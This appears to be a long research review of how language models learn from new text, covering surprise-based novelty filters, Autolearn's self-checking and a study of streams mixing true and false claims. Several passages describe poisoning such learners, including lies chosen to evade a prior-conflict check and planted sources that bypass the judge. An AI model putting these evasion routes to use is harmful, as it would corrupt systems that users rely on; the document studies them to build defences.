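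The image classifier in the same paper has a related detector, with an AUC between 0.93 and 1.0. Mouchon ran most of the classifier's tests with a single random seed, calibrated the threshold on one base set of classes, and did not check whether the threshold still works when those classes change in appearance.

### Recognising speakers

A follow-up, *Surprise-Gated Memory for Live Speaker Diarization* (Mouchon and Lainault, 2026), applies the same idea to live recordings, where a system must decide whether it has heard each voice before. It again uses three score bands. The system assigns speech that scores below 0.15 to the closest known speaker, creates a new speaker for scores above 0.45, and waits when the score is in between. Once a minute, it also regroups all the speech in the recording, which can undo earlier mistakes.

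Telling new voices from known ones was harder than telling concepts apart, with an AUC of 0.866. The final error rate in the table covers missed speech, false detections and speech assigned to the wrong person.

| Method | Meetings | Broadcasts |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold, no regrouping | 22.9% | 9.9% |
| Three bands, no regrouping | 20.8% | 11.1% |
| Three bands, regrouping the last two minutes | 23.5% | 18.4% |
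| Three bands, regrouping everything | 18.1% | 8.0% |
| Two bands (no waiting), regrouping everything | 17.1% | 7.7% |
| Hearing the whole recording first | 13.7% | 7.6% |

Most of the gain came from regrouping rather than the novelty score. Without regrouping, the three bands did worse than a single threshold on broadcasts, because the system never resolved the cases it had put off. Regrouping also makes the method unsuitable for live captions so far, because it can renumber speakers after the system has shown their labels. This raised the live error rate to 58.2% in meetings. The test covered only three meetings and five broadcasts, with one run of each, so small differences in the table mean little.

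Regrouping directly remedies error propagation, since the system keeps its evidence and can revise a wrong decision. It works because the recording itself contains evidence of who is speaking.

### Thresholds and shifting data

Thresholds are generally fragile when the data change, though they can sometimes still work. Mouchon and Lainault set theirs on meetings and used them unchanged on broadcasts. If a new camera added 0.3 to every score in the conversational system, known concepts would move from 0.14 to 0.44, and the model would hedge about everything it has learned. If the camera added 0.6, the model would ask users to explain things they had already taught it. The AUC would not reveal either problem, because new concepts would still score higher than known ones. A growing memory could cause the opposite error, where the model treats new concepts as known, because a new input is more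 likely to resemble something in a large collection by chance.

Changed conditions can also make the ranking itself less accurate. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) reports that some detectors fall to an AUC of around 0.5 when weather, lighting or sensor noise changes. Its method continually adjusts to incoming data and gained at least 9 percentage points under such changes on ImageNet, a large image collection. COUQ and CUAL do not address this problem because they assume that known classes keep their appearance.

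A detector can fail even if the world stays the same, because training changes the features it relies on. Gupta, Balia and colleagues (2025) tested over 450 combinations of detectors and continual-learning methods on CIFAR-100 in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning*. Distance-based detectors degraded most. Simple scores based on the classifier's output were the most dependable, but still weak. With ten tasks, one such score had an AUC of about 0.74 when the network retrained on all the data each time, and 0.65 with ordinary replay. Freezing the network avoids this problem but limits the system to the distinctions its original features can make.

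Researchers also disagree about what should count as novel. Some argue that a model should handle familiar things under new conditions and flag only new kinds of thing. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that in high-risk uses a detector should also flag familiar things if the conditions make the model's predictions unreliable. A learning filter should treat the two cases differently, because a dog in fog may be worth learning from but shouldn't be stored as a new animal. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) goes further, arguing that the features of an ordinary classifier often can't support such distinctions, because an input can be far away in feature space without being a new kind of thing.

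### When the answer is wrong

Once the detector fires, the system depends on the reply it gets. It computes the novelty score before the reply arrives, so the score is the same whether the reply is true or false.

The experiments mostly avoid this problem. Kaymak and colleagues state that no human took part in theirs, and the system read the correct label from the data set. COUQ and CUAL also learn from data set labels. In Kaymak and colleagues' design, a wrong label would do the most harm early on, because the second example labelled as a class moves the class's centre halfway towards that example, while the thirtieth moves it only a thirtieth of the way.

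Mouchon tested whether the conversational system remembers what users teach it, and it recalled 99.2% of 50 facts after the conversation was cleared. He also gave it three corrections, including that Mont Blanc is 4,806 metres high, not the 4,810 the model had learned in training. The system gave the corrected answer all three times because it instructs the model to use stored facts over its own knowledge. Mouchon did not test false explanations, but the design would handle a false height, such as 3,806 metres, in the same way.

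Suppose the university assistant worked this way and a student asked about a scholarship that was new to it. The score would be near 1.0, so the assistant would ask for an explanation and store whatever the student said, including a wrong closing date. When the next student asked, the scholarship would score around 0.14, and the assistant would confidently state the wrong date instead of asking a question that might have corrected it. A false thesis deadline might not trigger the detector at all, because the topic is familiar even when the date is wrong.

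*Lifelong Learning Dialogue Systems* (2020) lists wrong information from users, deliberate or not, as a major challenge for chatbots that learn by asking. *Lifelong and Continual Learning Dialogue Systems* (2022) proposes keeping each new fact in a separate store until K other randomly chosen users have confirmed it. This avoids judging individual users, but it assumes that their mistakes are independent. If each user independently has a 10% chance of confirming a false date, the chance that three in a row confirm it is 0.1%. If all three have read the same wrong message in a student group chat, the chance could be close to 100%.

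## Autolearn and the model that checks what surprised it

Mouchon's system asks a user about anything new. Autolearn, which Choi published in April 2026, is meant for a model that reads documents without a user to ask. When a passage surprises the model, the same model writes questions about it, checks the answers against what it has already learned, and adjusts its training according to how many answers pass this check.

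### From surprise to a weight update

The process has three stages. In the detection stage, the model computes a passage's average surprise per token, S, and flags the passage if

S > μ + λ · σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of S over passages whose content the model already knows, and λ sets how far above the mean a passage must score. In Choi's main experiment, μ was 1.25 nats and the threshold was 1.65.

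In the verification step, the model writes N questions and answers about each flagged passage. N is S times a constant, rounded up, so more surprising passages get more questions. "Existing" questions cover background the model should already know, "mechanism" questions cover the passage's claims and how they would work, and "implication" questions cover what would follow from those claims. The model has to answer the questions without seeing the passage.

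Suppose a passage reports that a newly discovered soil bacterium digests polyester. An existing question might ask what kind of chemical bond holds polyester together. A mechanism question might ask how a bacterium could break those bonds, and an implication question might ask what would happen to a polyester shirt buried in soil where the bacterium lives. The model continues if it fails an existing question, but if it fails a mechanism or implication question, the chain stops and the model writes a note about what seemed strange. The number of questions passed is k.

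In the last stage, k sets a parameter of AdamW, a common optimiser (the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes). For each weight, AdamW keeps a running average v of past squared gradients and divides each new step by its square root. Leaving out momentum and some corrections,

vₜ = β₂ · vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂) · gₜ²,  step ∝ gₜ / √vₜ

With the usual β₂ of 0.999, the average covers roughly the last 1,000 steps. Autolearn shortens it:

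β₂ = 0.999 · rᵏ

When r is 0.98, the value Choi prefers, ten passed questions lower β₂ to 0.82, so the average covers only the last five or six steps. k has no effect when r is 1.

Choi wants a well-verified passage to be able to displace the optimiser's old history, but lowering β₂ enlarges the immediate step only where the new gradient is smaller than the old ones. If past gradients for a weight had size 1 and a new one has size 4, the formula gives a relative step of about 4.0 with β₂ at 0.999 and 2.1 with β₂ at 0.82. A surprising passage will often produce large gradients, so lowering β₂ may sometimes weaken the learning it is meant to strengthen.

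The model trains on the question-and-answer pairs that were kept, excerpts from the passage, and the notes about strangeness. In the main version, every flagged passage contributes some training data, even if it fails the first question.

### Sixty passages

Choi tested Autolearn on Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, and trained only an adapter. Of the 60 passages, 20 described things the model knew, 20 described real discoveries made after its training data ended, and 20 were plausible but false, with one factual error each. Choi excluded one false passage from the analysis because its topic overlapped with another's.

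Surprise separated the familiar passages from the unfamiliar ones almost perfectly. The known passages averaged 1.25 nats and the others about 2.2, a gap of 3.52 standard deviations (Cohen's d). If both groups followed bell curves of equal width, that gap would give an AUC of 0.99. The filter flagged all 39 new and false passages and none of the known ones, but the lack of false alarms is fairly weak evidence because the threshold also came from known passages.

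The surprise score barely separated true discoveries from falsehoods (d = 0.12, equivalent to an AUC of about 0.53). The model had not seen either kind of passage before, and one wrong detail hardly changes an average over a whole passage.

Surprise can carry some information about truth when the comparison is easier. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024), researchers gave models two versions of the same abstract, one with the real result and one with an altered one. They counted the version with the lower perplexity as the model's choice, and by this measure models beat human experts. The two versions share their topic and most of their wording, so the difference in perplexity depends mainly on the result. A model that reads a single new document has no altered version to compare it with.

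Verification was meant to make up for this weakness, but it barely distinguished false passages from true ones. All 19 false passages went into training. Thirteen of them (68%) passed every question, as did 14 of the 20 true ones (70%). On average, false passages passed 79% of their questions and true passages 82%.

The number of questions passed was also unstable for some passages. When Choi repeated the checks several times, the total amount of training material hardly changed, but one passage about a chemistry discovery had one question out of two passed in one run and 18 out of 18 in another. The formula for β₂ uses k, the number passed, and ignores the total number of questions. With r at 0.98, the passage would therefore get a β₂ of 0.98 in the first run and 0.69 in the second.

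Choi blames the prompts for part of this, because the model often gave plausible answers from its earlier training instead of testing the passage's claims. Better questions would probably catch some errors, but they would not help with the bacterium, since all three questions about it have sensible answers whether or not anyone has found such a bacterium.

### Claims beyond the model's knowledge

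A consistency check can find a conflict between a new claim and what the model has already learned. If the model has learned nothing relevant to the claim, the claim and its denial will both pass the check, however many questions the model answers from the same knowledge.

A claim that conflicts with a model's earlier beliefs isn't necessarily false either. Metales and Grabenheinrich tested a check for such conflicts, and it was barely better than guessing (an AUC of 0.53) at distinguishing lies about known facts from genuine updates to the same kind of fact. Like InfoRS, Autolearn's check would tend to favour a made-up scholarship date over a real change to the thesis deadline.

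Tests of fact-checking show that larger models also struggle with claims beyond their knowledge. *RealFactBench* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested seven language models on claims from before 2024 and on claims from 2025, after the models' knowledge cutoffs. GPT-4o's F-score fell from 70% to 49%, and the correlation between its verdicts and the truth fell from 0.41 to about zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correlation fell less, from 0.47 to 0.29, so some models can still infer something about recent events. Both models are now old, but newer ones also have training cutoffs. Web search raised GPT-4o's overall F-score from 65% to 84%. This somewhat overstates the benefit of search, because the researchers re-tested only the claims that the model had first got wrong, so search could not turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

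A model's checks can also miss mistakes about things it has learned. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer in all 15 samples and in its default answer. A detector that looks for disagreement between samples had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 on ordinary errors, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on these. Such errors did not become rarer as model size increased to 72 billion parameters. Using a second model helped, because models seldom share these errors. Llama 3.1 70B repeated only 9.6% of the consistent errors made by Qwen2.5-14B. But a second model does not help with a discovery that neither model has learned about.

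Polished fabrications can also be hard for a model to detect. *BadScientist* (2025) tested language models on detecting fabricated research papers. The best combination of model and method was 67% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing, and most others were within a few points of guessing.

Choi accepts much of this. He writes that a model with a coherent but wrong view of the world will approve errors that fit it, and he calls a false conclusion assembled from correct mechanisms the blind spot of any check by a single model. He defends self-verification as the only option where no outside source of truth exists. He also argues that the learner has to do the checking itself, because another model's questions would probe that model's gaps rather than the learner's. That is a good reason for the learner to write the questions, but not for it to mark the answers as well, and Choi also recommends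 adding checks by other models.

### What the questions taught

Autolearn was better at teaching the content of a passage. To measure this, Choi paraphrased each passage and divided the model's perplexity on the paraphrase by its perplexity on the original. A model that has memorised the original word for word will have a high ratio. The last column below is a rough estimate of perplexity on the paraphrases, calculated by multiplying the two reported averages.

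| Training | Perplexity, original | Ratio | Perplexity, paraphrase (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.94 | 2.20 | 19.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the passages | 1.92 | 11.6 | 22.3 |
| Autolearn, r = 1 (no adjustment of β₂) | 5.95 | 2.68 | 15.9 |
| Autolearn, r = 0.98 | 5.94 | 2.69 | 16.0 |
| Autolearn, r = 0.9 | 5.46 | 3.04 | 16.6 |

Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model the exact wording but made paraphrases of the same facts slightly harder to predict, while Autolearn made them easier. Autolearn's gain was just as large with r set to 1, so it came from the question-and-answer format, not from the optimiser adjustment.

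Ordinary fine-tuning can do better than this. In another comparison, Choi's best attempt at it had a ratio of 2.19, almost the same as before training, while question-and-answer training reached 2.10. Question-and-answer training still had an advantage there, but a much smaller one than in the main table.

Choi also sampled the model's answers to measure how often it produced a new fact from a passage. The chance of a correct answer rose from 6% before training to 54% after, and the question-and-answer format beat ordinary fine-tuning on genuinely new facts. This is the best evidence that a model can learn something from a few passages without a person preparing the training material.

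Part of the advantage may come from the format of the test. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) argues that a model trained on facts can retrieve them mainly in the format used in training. A model trained on questions would then do well when tested with questions, even if it had learned no more than a model trained on plain text. This can't explain all of the advantage, since the paraphrases were ordinary prose, but it makes the comparison between the two formats harder to interpret.

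### Whether graded learning limits the harm

Choi argues that Autolearn can handle false passages without deciding whether to accept or reject them. A passage that fails early has a low k and should leave only a weak trace. Later reading can overwrite that trace, and weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights during training) will wear it away. He concedes that if a false passage passes every question, Autolearn treats it the same as a true one.

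His own results can test this reply. After training, he asked the model 70 questions of five kinds. The table shows the percentage it answered correctly.

| Training | New facts | Facts that the false passages got wrong | Topics near the new facts | Topics near the false claims | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 66% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61% | 65% | 96% | 76% | 98% |
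| Autolearn, r = 1 | 46% | 67% | 86% | 90% | 96% |
| Autolearn, r = 0.98 | 47% | 70% | 87% | 93% | 98% |
| Autolearn, r = 0.95 | 45% | 66% | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| Autolearn, r = 0.9 | 48% | 68% | 90% | 80% | 100% |

Ordinary fine-tuning did better on new facts in this test, the opposite of the result in the sampled test. The model answered 42% of the questions correctly before reading any passages, so many must have been answerable without them. The sampled test is therefore probably more sensitive.

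After training on the false passages with grading switched off (r = 1), the model still answered 90% of the questions near the false claims correctly, the same as before training, so something other than grading limited the harm in this test. Choi credits the setting of 0.98 with protecting this knowledge, but there were only ten such questions, and the gain from 90% to 93% is a third of one question. Stronger grading lowered the score to 80%, which Choi attributes to false content being committed too firmly.

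Ordinary fine-tuning did more damage to neighbouring topics. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) provides some independent evidence about how such damage arises. It describes a model that learned from one text that joy is the colour vermilion and then gave vermilion as the colour of sand and human skin. The less probable the key word had been before training, the more it leaked into unrelated answers, especially below a probability of about one in a thousand. A filter that picks surprising text would tend to pick text with this side effect.

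It is also unclear whether the model rejected the false claims at all. Even after ordinary fine-tuning, when it could predict the passages almost word for word, it scored 65% on the facts the passages got wrong, compared with 66% before. It already answered a third of these questions incorrectly, and replacing its own wrong answer with the passage's wouldn't change the score. Counting how often it repeated the passages' errors would show whether it had rejected them.

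A stricter version of Autolearn trains only on passages that pass every question. Choi considers it safer because, with r at 0.95, the score near the false claims rose to 98%. But the score on the facts that the false passages got wrong fell to 45%, below the 66% from before training, and the score on new facts fell to 33%. The stricter rule helps little because 68% of the false passages pass.

Other models differed mainly in how strictly they filtered their own training items. Phi-4 accepted only 15 items and learned almost nothing. Gemma 3 27B accepted 365, including most of the false passages, and correctly answered only 60% of the questions near the false claims. It is nearly twice the size of Qwen3-14B, so a larger model isn't automatically better at judging what it reads.

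Choi hasn't yet tested whether later reading corrects the errors that remain. Autolearn could make this harder, because training lowers a passage's surprise and the system gradually stops flagging what it has learned. One round lowered the average surprise of the flagged passages from 2.19 nats to 1.77, most of the way to the threshold of 1.65. Choi presents this decline as a safeguard against endless retraining, but it also means the model stops checking false passages once they are familiar.

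Choi suggests reading from varied sources, so that a true statement that contradicts a falsehood the model has learned would stand out as surprising and trigger a new check. But the same model would do that check, and having learned the falsehood may make it more likely to reject the correction. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that models trained on synthetic documents written to implant false facts rated such documents as more realistic than the original model did.

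## A test with true and false claims in one stream

Choi's test had only 19 false passages, and Autolearn trained on all of them, so it shows little about which checks would keep false material out. Metales and Grabenheinrich built a larger test, in which a small language model receives hundreds of true and false claims in one stream and the claims it accepts go into its weights. They first selected claims by surprise alone, then added a judge, a test for damage to old knowledge, a comparison with the original model's answers, and a check against trusted sources.

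### The stream

The study trains three models, which it calls students: Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Most experiments used the smallest, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Training updates only an adapter, not the original weights. Each claim is a short prompt plus the value that completes it, such as a person's birthplace.

| Kind of claim | How the researchers made it | Number |
|---|---|---|
| True new facts | Birthplace, profession, language, instrument or sport of 120 invented people | 400 |
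| Lies about invented people | Other facts about the same people, with a wrong value | Up to 200 |
| Lies about known facts | Real facts the student knows, with an altered value | Up to 200 |
| Legitimate updates | Altered real facts that count as true in the test's world | 100, in later experiments |

The invented people cannot have appeared in any student model's original training data, so facts about them are certain to be new. The stream never includes both a true and a false version of the same fact about them. The real facts come from CounterFact, a standard data set for research on editing the facts stored in models, which pairs each fact with a false alternative.

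The poison rate is the number of lies divided by the total number of new true facts and lies. The stream contains 400 true facts, with 171 lies added at a 30% poison rate and 400 at 50%, half of each kind. Every claim appears twice, in random order, and the student processes the stream in chunks of 16.

The surprise filter averages surprise over the tokens of the value alone and accepts claims that score above 1 nat per token. One nat corresponds to a probability of about 37%, so the filter skips values to which the student already assigns a fairly high probability. After each chunk, the adapter trains for eight steps on the accepted claims and 32 claims accepted earlier. The replay buffer keeps the 512 most surprising accepted claims, so a very surprising false claim, once accepted, also has a good chance of being replayed. Another term in the training loss penalises the student for drifting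 from the original model on sentences about other known facts.

### When a lie counts as absorbed

After training, Metales and Grabenheinrich checked every lie in the stream, including those the filter had skipped. A lie about an invented person counts as absorbed if the student ranks the false value first among the 12 to 18 possible values, which would happen about 6% of the time by chance. A lie about a known fact counts as absorbed if the student assigns a higher probability to the altered value than to the true one. None of the lies about known facts met this criterion before training, because the test used only facts that the student already ranked correctly.

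The two rates aren't strictly comparable. A false birthplace has to outrank at least 11 alternatives, while an altered real fact has to outrank only one, although that one starts out ranked higher.

A separate measure, lies per 1,000 learned claims, counts the lies the student trained on, not the lies it reproduces afterwards. Two systems can train on the same proportion of lies and still absorb different numbers of them.

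### What surprise let in

The student that selected claims by surprise absorbed 99 to 100% of the lies about known facts at every poison rate, and 68 to 86% of the lies about invented people. Overall, it absorbed 84 to 93% of the lies. It also learned 80% of the true new facts at a poison rate of 30%, so the filter did find new material as intended.

To find out how much of this was due to surprise, Metales and Grabenheinrich trained another student on a random selection from each chunk, as large as the surprise selection, with the same replay and averaging. The two students trained on almost the same share of lies, 254 and 257 per 1,000 learned claims. The difference was well within chance variation (95% confidence interval −15 to +9). Both figures are close to the share in the whole stream, where 171 of 671 claims, including the 100 updates, were lies (255 per 1,000).

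Selecting by surprise therefore didn't filter out lies, but it didn't raise their overall share either. The system did absorb more of the lies about known facts, 99.5% compared with 88.9% under random selection, and the confidence interval for the difference was 9 to 13 points. A lie about a known fact is always surprising at first, so the surprise filter always selects it, while random selection sometimes skips it.

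The overall share of false claims might not stay level in other streams. Nearly every claim in this stream, true or false, was new to the student when it first appeared, and there were no familiar truths. Suppose the university assistant receives 1,000 messages, of which 900 repeat what it already knows, 70 are new and true, and 30 are false. A filter that skipped exactly the familiar ones would keep 100 messages, 30 of them false, while a random 100 would contain about three false ones. Selecting by surprise would concentrate the false messages in such a stream because it concentrates everything new.

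### Reciting a lie and using it

The absorption figures compare probabilities in the wording used for training. When Metales and Grabenheinrich let the students answer freely, the surprise-driven student stated 98% of the lies about known facts, up from none before training and close to the 99.5% above. But when they rephrased the question, students across the systems they compared gave the learned value for only 39 to 41% of the true new facts and 3 to 37% of the lies about known facts.

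O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, help to explain this gap. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 20 invented facts, one after another. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. For each fact, some models trained on the same statement repeated in two formats, and others on 24 varied examples that reworded the fact, asked about it or drew a consequence from it. Models trained on repeated statements could often recite a fact without being able to use it, for instance to say whether a Zorvathine vessel could hold liquid nitrogen. After training on all 20 facts, these models correctly answered only 1% of the questions about the earlier ones, compared with 46% for models trained on varied examples.

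A lie learned from one short sentence may therefore do less damage than an absorption rate of 99% suggests. But forgetting is not a reliable safeguard. O'Neill and colleagues found that when a model trained on repeated statements could no longer use a fact to answer any question, it still retained a median of 69% of the rise in the original statement's log-probability. A student may likewise retain a lie that it has stopped repeating. In a stream where many users reword the same lie, the student would also receive it as varied examples.

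### A judge for every claim

The most direct addition is a judge, a second system that labels each surprising claim true or false and passes only those it labels true to training. With a judge that is always right, the student learned 86% of the new facts at a poison rate of 30%, slightly more than with surprise alone. It also kept 98% of a set of untouched old facts, compared with 93% with surprise alone. Metales and Grabenheinrich think that rejecting false claims about known facts prevented the updates that interfere most with the student's existing knowledge.

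They then simulated judges with 60 to 90% accuracy that always gave the same verdict on the same claim. The student learned nearly every lie the judge approved and very few others. At a poison rate of 30%, a judge with 60% accuracy passes 12 of every 30 lies and 42 of every 70 truths, so the expected share of lies among accepted claims is 12 of 54, or 22%. The measured share was 22.2%, and it was 5.3% for a judge with 90% accuracy. Weaker judges also rejected more truths, and the share of new facts the student learned fell from 80% to 60% as accuracy fell from 90% to 60%.

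Adding a judge thus moves the problem from the student to the judge. This is an improvement if the judge is good, but its average accuracy is weak evidence of how well it would handle claims chosen to fool it.

### Tests for damage to old knowledge

Another approach is to train first and check afterwards. *STABLE* (Hoy and Celik, 2025) trains a series of adapter updates and measures how much each one makes the model forget before merging it. Forgetting is measured by the fall in correct answers on earlier questions, the fall in the model's confidence in its own answers, or the change in its output probabilities. If the forgetting exceeds a budget, the method scales the update down just enough to stay within it, and rejects the update if even a small version fails. Over sequences of eight updates to a 7-billion-parameter model, the budget based on correct answers gave the largest total improvement,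 0.40 against 0.22 and 0.15 for the other two. The method does not check whether the new material is true.

Metales and Grabenheinrich tried a simplified gate that undid an update if accuracy on known facts fell by more than two points. At a poison rate of 30%, the student trained with this gate learned 17% of the new facts and kept 90% of the old ones, no better than a student that trained on every claim (19% and 92%). Neither student used replay, which probably explains why both learned so little. At a poison rate of 50%, the gate undid 94 of 100 updates.

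They had higher hopes for a statistical test on 200 known facts unrelated to the stream. For each fact i, dᵢ is how far the student's preference for the true answer over a false one has dropped, in nats per token. The test adds these up in batches of 25:

Λₙ = (δ / σ²) · (Σ dᵢ − n · (μ₀ + δ/2))

Here n is the number of facts scored so far and σ² is the variance of their drops. μ₀ is the largest average drop to expect from clean training, set at 0.446 based on runs without lies, and δ is the additional drop that counts as harm, 0.203. A fact therefore raises the total if its drop exceeds about 0.55. If the total reaches 2.77, the test flags the update as harmful and restores the earlier adapter. If the total falls to −1.56, the test keeps the update. Between those values, it continues to the next batch.

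The table shows the effect of this test when it runs alongside a simulated judge.

| Judge's accuracy | Updates undone per run | Lies among learned claims, without test | With test | New facts learned, without test | With test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 26.3 | 22.2% | 22.0% | 60% | 46% |
| 70% | 38.3 | 15.3% | 14.7% | 67% | 40% |
| 80% | 15.3 | 9.8% | 10.2% | 71% | 63% |
| 90% | 2.0 | 5.3% | 5.3% | 80% | 79% |

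The test reduced learning and left the share of lies almost unchanged. Each update mixes true claims with lies the judge has missed, so undoing it discards both. With the 70% judge, lies absorbed fell from 31% to 20%, but only because the student learned less of everything, and a lower learning rate would have the same effect. Metales and Grabenheinrich's explanation is that a lie about one fact hardly changes the student's answers about others. A test built from facts closely related to each incoming claim might work better, but they have not tried one.

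This seems to contradict *In Praise of Stubbornness*, in which Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues (2025) found severe damage to unrelated knowledge. They taught GPT-2 models 2,000 facts, then 1,000 more, then 1,000 updates that contradicted the second group. Accuracy on the first 2,000 facts, which were unrelated to the updates, dropped below 60% even when they used only 10 to 100 updates. Adding facts that contradicted nothing did little harm. Model size doesn't explain the difference between the studies, because GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and is larger than any of the students in the newer study, suffered the same kind of damage. Replay and the penalty for drift probably protect the students.

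Greater damage would make a regression test more sensitive, but the test still would not distinguish lies from true updates, because both contradict the old fact. In Metales and Grabenheinrich's later experiments, systems that learned most of the 100 legitimate updates lost about five points on untouched facts. A stricter test would presumably have undone many of those updates.

### Conflict with what the original model knew

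A lie about a known fact contradicts something the student learned before any user spoke to it. Metales and Grabenheinrich measure this with the original model, before any adapter training. The model answers the prompt itself, and the prior-conflict gap is the surprise of the claim c minus the surprise of the model's own answer ŷ:

g(c) = s₀(c) − s₀(ŷ)

The check holds a claim for review if the gap is at least 6 nats per token, which means the claimed value is at least about 400 times less probable per token than the model's own answer. For example, if the original model gives its own answer a probability of 0.5 and the claimed value 0.001, the gap is 6.9 − 0.7 = 6.2 nats, so the check holds the claim for review.

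The comparison has to use the original model. In a pilot with the current adapter, the check held back 46% of the true claims, because the student had become overconfident in patterns it had just learned.

Clemente and colleagues had already shown that GPT-2's activations and gradients can be used to tell whether a fact is novel, familiar or conflicting. They trained simple classifiers on these internals and reached 95% accuracy with the ordinary pretrained model. The prior-conflict gap takes less computation because it needs only output probabilities.

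The table shows what the smallest student's check held back at three thresholds, on a fresh set with 200 claims of each kind.

| Threshold | Lies about known facts | True new facts | Lies about invented people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 92% | 42% | 46% |
| 6 | 76% | 27% | 29% |
| 8 | 54% | 14% | 14% |

The gap separated lies about known facts from true new facts with an AUC of 0.83 for the smallest student, 0.82 for the larger Qwen model and 0.78 for Llama. Without a judge, the check cut absorption of these lies from nearly 100% to 24%. Combined with a simulated judge, it cut absorption to between a fifth and a third of the level with the judge alone.

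For lies about invented people, the AUC was 0.49 to 0.50, no better than guessing. The model has no knowledge of these people for a claim to contradict. The check still holds back more than a quarter of the claims about them, both true and false, partly because of how the prompts are worded. For example, "The profession of X is" strongly favours an answer that starts with "a".

The AUC for distinguishing lies about known facts from legitimate updates was only 0.53. In one set of runs, the check held back 77% of the lies and 75% of the updates. This result was almost guaranteed, because both kinds of claim are altered CounterFact values and differ only in which ones the researchers declared true. Real updates may be somewhat easier to recognise, since a new office holder is more likely to be a known politician than a random name. But a careful liar would also choose a plausible name, so the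 result probably holds for lies made to look like news.

A simpler score, the original model's confidence in its own answer, worked about as well. It separated lies about known facts from true new facts with an AUC of 0.84, 0.80 and 0.88 for the three students. Because this score is computed without looking at the claim, it can't detect whether the claim is false. It picks out familiar topics, and in this comparison every claim about a familiar topic was a lie. The gap helps when the stream also includes true statements of known facts, because it is usually small for them, whereas high confidence alone would flag them.

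The check also preserves the original model's mistakes, because a correction to something the model learned wrongly looks like a contradiction. An attacker with access to the original model can get around the check by choosing lies that it doesn't flag. The check is probably best used to sort claims before a method that takes more compute. Placed ahead of the judge, it reduced judge calls per run from about 661 to 374.

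### Letting trusted sources overrule the check

The university may really move its thesis deadline, and a check that holds back three quarters of such changes would leave the assistant out of date. Metales and Grabenheinrich therefore added an exception. If the prior check holds back a claim but a trusted source states the same value, the student still learns it, without review by the judge.

The next table shows the results at a 30% poison rate with a simulated judge that is 90% accurate, both when sources exist for all true claims and when they exist for only half.

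| Sources | System | Updates learned | New facts learned | Known-fact lies absorbed | Old facts kept | Lies per 1,000 learned claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Judge | 90% | 79% | 18% | 92% | 42 |
| All | Judge and prior check | 24% | 60% | 7% | 97% | 33 |
| All | Both, with source exception | 98% | 79% | 11% | 91% | 18 |
| Half | Judge | 90% | 81% | 18% | 93% | 44 |
| Half | Judge and prior check | 24% | 60% | 7% | 97% | 32 |
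| Half | Both, with source exception | 62% | 72% | 9% | 94% | 24 |

The exception recovered all the true claims the check had held back when all of them had sources, and about half when half had sources. The complete system also trained on the smallest share of lies, partly because the extra true claims made the remaining lies a smaller fraction of the total.

No lie entered through the exception, but none could have, because the runs were designed so that no source supported a lie. Metales and Grabenheinrich then removed this restriction and provided sources for half of the claims. When an attacker planted matching sources for 10% of the lies about known facts, lies rose from 23 to 35 per 1,000 learned claims. With planted sources for 30% of them, lies rose to 65 per 1,000, more than the 41 with the judge alone, and the student repeated 29% of the lies about known facts, up from 8%.

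A planted source does so much harm because it lets a claim bypass both other checks. The exception for sourced claims overrules the prior check, and claims that qualify for it never reach the judge. Sending them to the judge as well would close this gap only if the judge could tell real sources from planted ones.

When 30% of the sourced updates came with a source that still gave the old value, the system accepted no lies, but the share of updates it learned fell from 63% to 48%. In the thesis deadline example, one old page on the university's website would be enough to keep the assistant using the wrong date.

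### Real judges and sourced updates

The simulated judge approves false claims and rejects true ones equally often. Real language models were much stricter. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was the judge and half of the invented people had a source, it approved about 2 of roughly 170 false claims, but it also rejected about half of the true ones, almost exactly those without a source. The student learned 51% of the new facts, compared with 86% under the perfect judge.

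Metales and Grabenheinrich then used two locally run models as judges, phi4 with 14 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion. In the prompt, they described the judge as a strict fact-checker, stated that any source given was correct, and asked for a one-word answer. The table shows the share of claims each judge accepted.

| Claim | phi4 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lie about a known fact | 5.9% | 4.0% |
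| Lie about an invented person | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| True new fact, with source | 99% | 65% |
| True new fact, no source | 0% | 0% |
| Legitimate update, with source | 30% | 40% |
| Legitimate update, no source | 4% | 1% |

phi4 accepted 99% of sourced facts about people it had never heard of, but only 30% of sourced updates to facts it knew. It could evidently follow a source, and stopped doing so when the source contradicted what it had learned. One excuse for the judges is that CounterFact includes facts that don't normally change, such as an actor's mother tongue. A source that reports a new mother tongue looks like a mistake, and a judge might accept a new thesis deadline more readily.

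Other studies suggest that the problem is real but that its size depends heavily on which model is the judge. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, asked language models to grade answers against a reference answer after replacing the correct reference with a wrong one. A judge that follows instructions should accept any answer that matches the reference. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by up to 48.7 points after the swap, while the newer GPT-5 lost less than 3. The ordinary version of Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters lost up to 49.3 points, and the version that reasons before answering lost up to 13.8.

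On the science questions where GPT-4o did worst, firmer instructions reduced its loss only to 34.1 points, and asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2. Lee and colleagues suggest that reasoning led the model to use more of its own knowledge when the conflict was large.

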